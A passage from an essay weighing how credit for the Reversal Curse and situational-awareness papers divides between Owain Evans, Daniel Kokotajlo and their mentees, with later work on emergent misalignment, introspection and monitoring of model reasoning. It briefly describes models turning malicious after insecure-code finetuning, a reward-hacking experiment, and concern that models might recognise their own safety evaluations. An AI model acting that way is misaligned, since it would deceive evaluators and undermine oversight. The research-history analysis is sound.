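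His role as primary writer is open to a similar doubt, since a writer can give an experiment a purpose that nobody had in mind when they ran it. But Open Philanthropy's grant for evaluating situational awareness dates from April 2023, months before the paper came out, so here the purpose came early.

The weakest support for the conclusion is the premise that the Reversal Curse paper grew out of the situational awareness paper. Berglund and colleagues accept the connection, writing that the earlier paper "inspired this line of research". But a project can lead to a discovery because of the question it set out to study or because the people working on it happened to notice something odd, and here both played a part. Anyone who studies what models infer from their training data has a reason to care whether the order of a sentence matters. But there is no sign that Evans or Kokotajlo expected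 order to matter this much, and Kokotajlo's 2022 proposal was about whether a model could recognise itself.

The argument therefore explains why this group was finetuning models on invented facts, but it does much less to explain what they found.

### The case for the scholars' initiative

This argument starts from the fact that the group doesn't credit Evans or Kokotajlo with designing or implementing any experiment in either paper. A defender of the mentors could reply that contribution statements leave out suggestions made in meetings. That reply carries some weight because there is a sign that Evans suggests experiments.

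In September 2023, Evans used a biased coin as an example in his replies on the forum. The following year his group published *Connecting the Dots*, which turned that example into an experiment. Each training document reported a single coin flip, and the finetuned model could then say whether the coin was biased. In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans said he found this surprising because one flip gives almost no evidence of bias, so the model has to combine perhaps 50 or 100 of them. He doubted that a person who saw one flip a day could do it.

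Evans had publicly described the idea behind one of that paper's experiments the year before, although readers would naturally credit the experiments to its first authors, Johannes Treutlein and Dami Choi. He may have been repeating something a member of his group had already proposed, so this doesn't prove he thought of it. It does show how an idea could come from Evans and end up in an experiment under other people's names.

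Balesni and Stickland noticed the Reversal Curse while working on something else, which looks like initiative on their part. But Evans considers the curse a basic result, which would mean that choosing the research area was most of the work.

That objection doesn't account for how common failure is in this kind of research. The group's first attempts to get a model to act on a description of a chatbot also failed, so a model that can't produce a name looks at first like another failed run. Someone had to suspect that this failure meant something, and the group credits only Balesni and Stickland with anything like that.

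Berglund's design of the main tests is the strongest of the three premises. He and his co-authors write that they "set out to prove a negative result" and that this is hard to do rigorously, because there could always be some setup in which models avoid the curse. A good experiment therefore had to give the models every reasonable chance to succeed. Some of Berglund's methods for doing this resemble those in the earlier test suite, but Tong designed that suite, so if Berglund borrowed them, he borrowed from another scholar.

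This premise doesn't establish that Berglund, or any other scholar, decided to turn the failure into a paper. Testing a suspected failure well takes different skills from judging that it deserves months of work, and the group doesn't record who made that judgement. The argument is convincing about how the Reversal Curse was found and established, but it doesn't show why the group pursued it.

### Balesni and Korbak

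If "scholar" means someone whom MATS names as a scholar on these papers, much of the evidence for the scholars' initiative no longer applies. Balesni was one of the two discoverers. He also designed the experiment on reliable sources, and Korbak designed the one on reward hacking. The four scholars on MATS's list were responsible for only the first of the three numbered groups of experiments in the situational awareness paper.

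Balesni and Korbak were both Evans's mentees in 2023, but MATS notes that he also mentors through other programmes, so this doesn't show that they were MATS scholars. Balesni describes himself as one, so his absence from MATS's list may be an oversight. Korbak has made no similar statement.

Both men can be grouped with the scholars when asking whether the ideas came from Evans and Kokotajlo or from the people they supervised, and the argument is as strong as before. But they may not belong in that group when asking what the MATS programme produced, and it would be wrong to credit the programme with their experiments. "Mentees" is therefore a safer word than "scholars" for all six.

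### How Evans says he works

Evans gave his fullest account of where his research ideas come from in the 2024 interview. He began by crediting his collaborators and naming the people who had led two recent projects. He then said he sets aside time away from reading and running experiments to think about how language models work, which is "mostly solo work with a pen and paper or whiteboard". He also gets ideas from talking to AI safety researchers outside the project, and from having prompted and finetuned models himself since 2020.

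He looks for areas that need "conceptual or philosophical work", such as situational awareness, then tries to define the concept and find experiments that begin to measure it.

The situational awareness paper fits this description almost perfectly, but Evans was describing his general habits, not how the paper came about. He gave the interview about a year after the paper appeared, and the paper had probably shaped how he described those habits. The interviewer had also asked how Evans comes up with ideas, so there is little reason to expect an answer about his mentees' ideas.

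Evans said he is always trying to think of "good experiment paradigms", meaning setups from which a group can learn a lot. If he worked this way in early 2023, he would have had opinions about the experiments as well as the concepts, including how to test whether a model can act on a description. Tong could still have designed the suite, but she would have done so in conversation with someone who had thought about the problem.

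Evans also praised OpenAI's finetuning service, on which both 2023 papers depended, for letting researchers try many things cheaply.

Evans also had a habit of asking people about results before publishing them. He asked AI researchers about the Reversal Curse before that paper came out. Before publishing *Connecting the Dots*, he informally asked alignment researchers whether they thought models could do what the paper tested, and for most of the results they said no. He later did a survey before releasing the work on emergent misalignment described below. Asking doesn't require designing an experiment, but it helps show which results are worth a paper. It's plausible that this was much of what Evans contributed once Balesni and Stickland had seen the failure.

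In the 2024 interview, the interviewer passed on a question from Kaufmann, who asked whether results such as the Reversal Curse could help companies build more capable models. Evans answered that the group had consulted someone at a top AI lab before releasing the paper, because an outsider would be less biased. He didn't name the person. The information hazard review that the group credits to Balesni and Evans therefore had some outside input. The question also suggests that Kaufmann, one of the scholars, still had doubts about the risk a year later or thought the public should hear the answer.

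### The discovery of emergent misalignment

The best later comparison is with emergent misalignment, because Evans has explained in some detail who did what. In that project, researchers finetuned a model on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a hidden security flaw. The model became malicious more generally and gave disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as naming leading Nazis as the historical figures it would invite to dinner.

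Evans told Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, how this happened. His group was working on another paper, about whether finetuned models can describe behaviour they learned only from examples. For instance, they had trained models to prefer risky choices and then asked the models to describe themselves. They wanted one more example, and Evans suggested a dataset of secure and insecure code from an older Anthropic paper.

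The models trained on insecure code could say that they sometimes wrote code with vulnerabilities. When the group asked them to rate their own alignment from 0 to 100, they gave themselves low scores. Jan Betley, the first author, wondered whether the models really were misaligned more broadly. He tried open-ended questions and got the answers about Nazis. Evans was sceptical at first, since the finetuning might have damaged the model and made its answers random. The group compared it with other finetuned models to rule that out.

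Evans said the discovery was made "in a way by accident" and gave a lot of the credit to Betley, who asked the question that turned an odd self-rating into a finding. But Evans did more than manage the project. He had proposed the dataset that produced the effect, though for a different purpose, and his doubts shaped the tests that followed.

If the Reversal Curse had a similar history, both arguments would be partly right. Evans would have set up the conditions for the discovery, Balesni and Stickland would have seen that something was wrong, and Berglund would have ruled out dull explanations. There is no evidence, however, that Evans chose the data in which the failure first appeared. Noticing the Reversal Curse may also have taken more persistence, because a model that can't recall a name doesn't get attention immediately, as one that praises Nazis does.

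Evans described another accident in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. His group had finetuned a model on about 200 examples in which it gave a 19th-century name when asked to name a bird. The model then began to behave as if it were living in that century, and gave the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The group had been trying to understand some strange earlier findings, not to produce this effect.

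Unexpected findings seem to be common in Evans's group, so the Reversal Curse looks less like a lucky exception. This pattern needs some caution, because researchers rarely give interviews about accidents that led nowhere. It still suggests that the people around Evans feel free to follow up odd results, and a mentor has a good deal of influence over that.

### The same questions with different people

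Evans has continued to work on the questions from 2023, mostly with new people. His list of papers includes *Tell, Don't Show*, written with Alexander Meinke in December 2023. It studies how statements of fact in the training data affect what a model does, which is very close to out-of-context reasoning. *Connecting the Dots* and *Me, Myself, and AI* followed in 2024. The latter is a set of tests for situational awareness, and its first author was Rudolf Laine.

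*Me, Myself, and AI* tested situational awareness directly, which the 2023 group had thought premature. It has about 17 tasks and 12,000 questions, and the group tried it on 19 models. One task tests whether a model can tell pretraining text, finetuning text and capability tests apart, which was the second condition of the 2023 definition. Another gives one instruction for AI systems and a different one for humans, such as answering in German if it is an AI and in English otherwise, so a model can succeed only by using the fact that it is an AI. Out-of-context Chatbots did not test this self-locating knowledge.

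A third line of work is on introspection, the one ability in Kokotajlo's July 2022 proposal that the 2023 definition had omitted. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Evans and his colleagues trained two models on the same data about how the first one behaves, and checked whether the first could predict itself better than the second. Evans told Filan that a model with some access to its own internal state should have this advantage, and most of the models they tested did. Kokotajlo isn't an author, but by 2024 Evans's group had tested all three abilities in his proposal.

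The topics stayed much the same while most of the junior researchers changed. This is probably the best later evidence that the mentors set the agenda, since a constant topic most naturally comes from the person who was there throughout.

However, Evans's papers from 2021 and 2022 are about truthfulness, forecasting and how models express uncertainty, and none of their titles mentions situational awareness. His interest in the new topics shows up in 2023, when these scholars worked with him. Either he brought the topics to them or some of the topics came out of working with them. For situational awareness, the early grant and Cotra's remark in February 2023 make it much more likely that he brought the topic. For out-of-context reasoning, the later papers fit both possibilities equally well, because his list of papers would look the same if a mentee had proposed the topic in the spring of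 2023 and he had liked it.

People also chose to work with Evans because of his earlier papers, so later mentees would have arrived already interested in these subjects. Their work can't show how much freedom the 2023 scholars had before those papers existed.

In Evans's group, the person who leads a project did not necessarily choose its topic. On nearly all of his papers since 2023, a mentee or junior colleague is the first author and Evans is listed last or near the end. He also describes the work this way, telling Qureshi that Adam Karvonen had led a 2025 project on training models to describe the internal states of models in words. Berglund's place as first author of the Reversal Curse paper is therefore normal for the group and doesn't mean that Evans was less involved than usual.

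Readers can nonetheless associate a whole line of research with a first author. When Filan brought up *Connecting the Dots*, he remembered it as "some Lukas Berglund paper", although Berglund isn't an author, and Evans had to tell him who wrote it.

### What the authors did afterwards

The table shows which of the seven other authors appear on later papers in Evans's list, and the positions he gives for his mentees. The page may shorten some author lists, so a missing name is only weak evidence that the person did not co-author a paper.

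| Author | Later work with Evans | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund | None listed | US AI Safety Institute |
| Stickland | None listed | UK AI Safety Institute |
| Kaufmann | None listed | PhD student in Toronto, formerly UK AI Safety Institute |
| Tong | None listed | Anthropic |
| Balesni | Situational awareness tests, two-hop reasoning, monitoring of written reasoning | Apollo Research |
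| Korbak | Introspection, two-hop reasoning, monitoring of written reasoning | UK AI Safety Institute, formerly Anthropic |
| Kokotajlo | None listed | Not listed as a mentee |

Only Balesni and Korbak, the two whom MATS doesn't name as scholars, kept publishing with Evans on closely related questions. This is only weak evidence that the questions weren't the four scholars' own, because most of them went to work for institutions with their own research priorities, and what people publish after taking a job is a poor guide to what interested them before. Evans's list also wouldn't include any work the scholars did on these questions without him.

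Balesni and Korbak are the clearest case of mentees taking over part of the agenda. After designing experiments in Evans's project, they led a 2025 paper, as its first two authors, on whether people can keep models safe by reading the models' written reasoning. Evans is one of its many co-authors. The question grew out of his project and is the counterpart to out-of-context reasoning. Evans had already connected the two topics in a December 2023 talk, so the idea wasn't new to the group.

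### Whether others would have found the Reversal Curse

Other researchers found the same failure at almost the same time, so we can ask what would have happened without this project. According to Berglund and colleagues, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published their version a few days after the Reversal Curse paper. They trained language models from scratch on invented data and found that the models completely failed to recall facts in reverse, even when the data contained varied versions of each fact. They also found signs of the problem in existing GPT models. Their experiments tested much the same thing as Berglund's first two, and are better evidence in one respect, because they show that the failure isn't limited to finetuning.

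Roger Grosse and colleagues found the Reversal Curse with a very different method, while studying how much individual training examples influence a model's output. The order effect also appeared when models translated between languages. Their method relies on a series of approximations, and all their results are for private models that outsiders can't examine, so they could not have given the public the simple demonstration that Berglund's experiments did.

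There were also earlier hints of the Reversal Curse. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a way to change a single fact stored in a model, and found that a change in one direction did not carry over to the other. Mor Geva and colleagues argued that models store facts as one-way links from a key to a value. A reader of that work could have predicted the Reversal Curse, although Berglund and colleagues call it circumstantial evidence and their own test direct.

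"The Reversal Curse" also sketches an explanation that makes independent discovery unsurprising. Training a model on "A is B" adjusts it to predict B after A, which may add information about B to its representation of A. That step doesn't reward the model for also adding information about A to its representation of B, even though this would be useful later. If that is right, every model trained this way had the failure, and anyone who tested recall in both directions could have found it.

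Allen-Zhu and Li's work is clearer evidence than Grosse's that the discovery didn't require Evans's agenda. Grosse's project was less separate from that agenda, since he commented on both 2023 papers and one of his co-authors was Ethan Perez, probably the "Ethan" in Cotra's talk. There's no reason to doubt Evans's statement that others found the curse independently, but some of these people talked to each other.

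This weakens both arguments about the Reversal Curse paper. The discovery didn't require the mentors' agenda, since Allen-Zhu and Li apparently managed without it, nor did it require Balesni and Stickland's alertness or Berglund's design. Without any of these, researchers would probably still have learned of the failure that autumn, but they would have lacked the name, the example about Tom Cruise's mother, and an experiment that anyone could repeat for about $100. These helped more people understand the finding sooner, and most of the credit for them goes to Berglund, Evans and whoever chose the example.

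No concurrent work replaces the situational awareness paper in the same way. The closest is the study by Krasheninnikov, Krueger and their co-author, which resembles Balesni's experiment on reliable sources. But that study doesn't test whether a model will behave like a chatbot it has only read about, and it is much harder to imagine someone building that test without first worrying that a model might read about its own safety evaluation.
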